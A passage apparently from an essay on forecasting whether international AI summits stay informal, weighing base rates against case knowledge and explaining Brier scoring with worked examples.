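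Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long-running study of political forecasts by 284 experts, found that simple rules extrapolating from the past did better than the experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, compared human judgment with formulas across 136 studies in medicine and psychology and found that the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, though the two did equally well in many of the studies and the humans were clearly better in a few.

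None of this research tested five-year forecasts for international bodies, and the medical formulas used data on far more than 19 deaths. Case knowledge should override the base rate when it is decisive, as it is in predicting the Geneva summit. The base rate is most useful for forecasts about 2030 or 2031, for which today's news provides very little evidence.

AI's novelty is a good reason to be less certain. If AI changes politics so much that the past is no guide, a forecaster has no basis for being 95 percent confident either that the summits will survive or that they will collapse.

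### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

> (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The forecast of 70 percent that the summit series will still be informal scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it is, and (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49, if it isn't. Answering 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25.

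A forecaster who says 90 percent will score 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70 percent, the average score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, compared with 0.21 for someone who said 70 percent. Overconfidence leads to worse scores in the long run, but on this single question the overconfident forecaster has a 70 percent chance of getting the better score.

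To score all five outcomes, a forecaster adds up the squared errors. If the summits are still informal, the score is 0.30² + 0.03² + 0.11² + 0.11² + 0.05², or 0.12. If another institution has absorbed them, the score is 1.30. A forecast of 20 percent for every outcome would score 0.80 whatever happened.

Almost any forecaster can score well on an easy question. Metaculus has a closed question on whether a US–China AI treaty would follow a TikTok ban or forced sale. The forecast was 1 percent and the answer was no, for a score of 0.0001. A forecast of 5 percent would have scored 0.0025, which is also excellent. It is fairer to compare a forecast with a simple one on the same question. For the summits, the simple forecast could be the 83 percent from older data alone, which would score 0.03 if they are still informal and 0.69 if they aren't. Comparing the two forecasts across many arrangements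 would show whether the adjustments help.

A forecaster would learn faster by asking each December whether each AI arrangement will meet, publish something or gain a secretariat in the coming year than by waiting until 2034 for one score. Ten arrangements over five years would give 50 scores for each question, though one bad year in US-China relations could worsen several scores at once.
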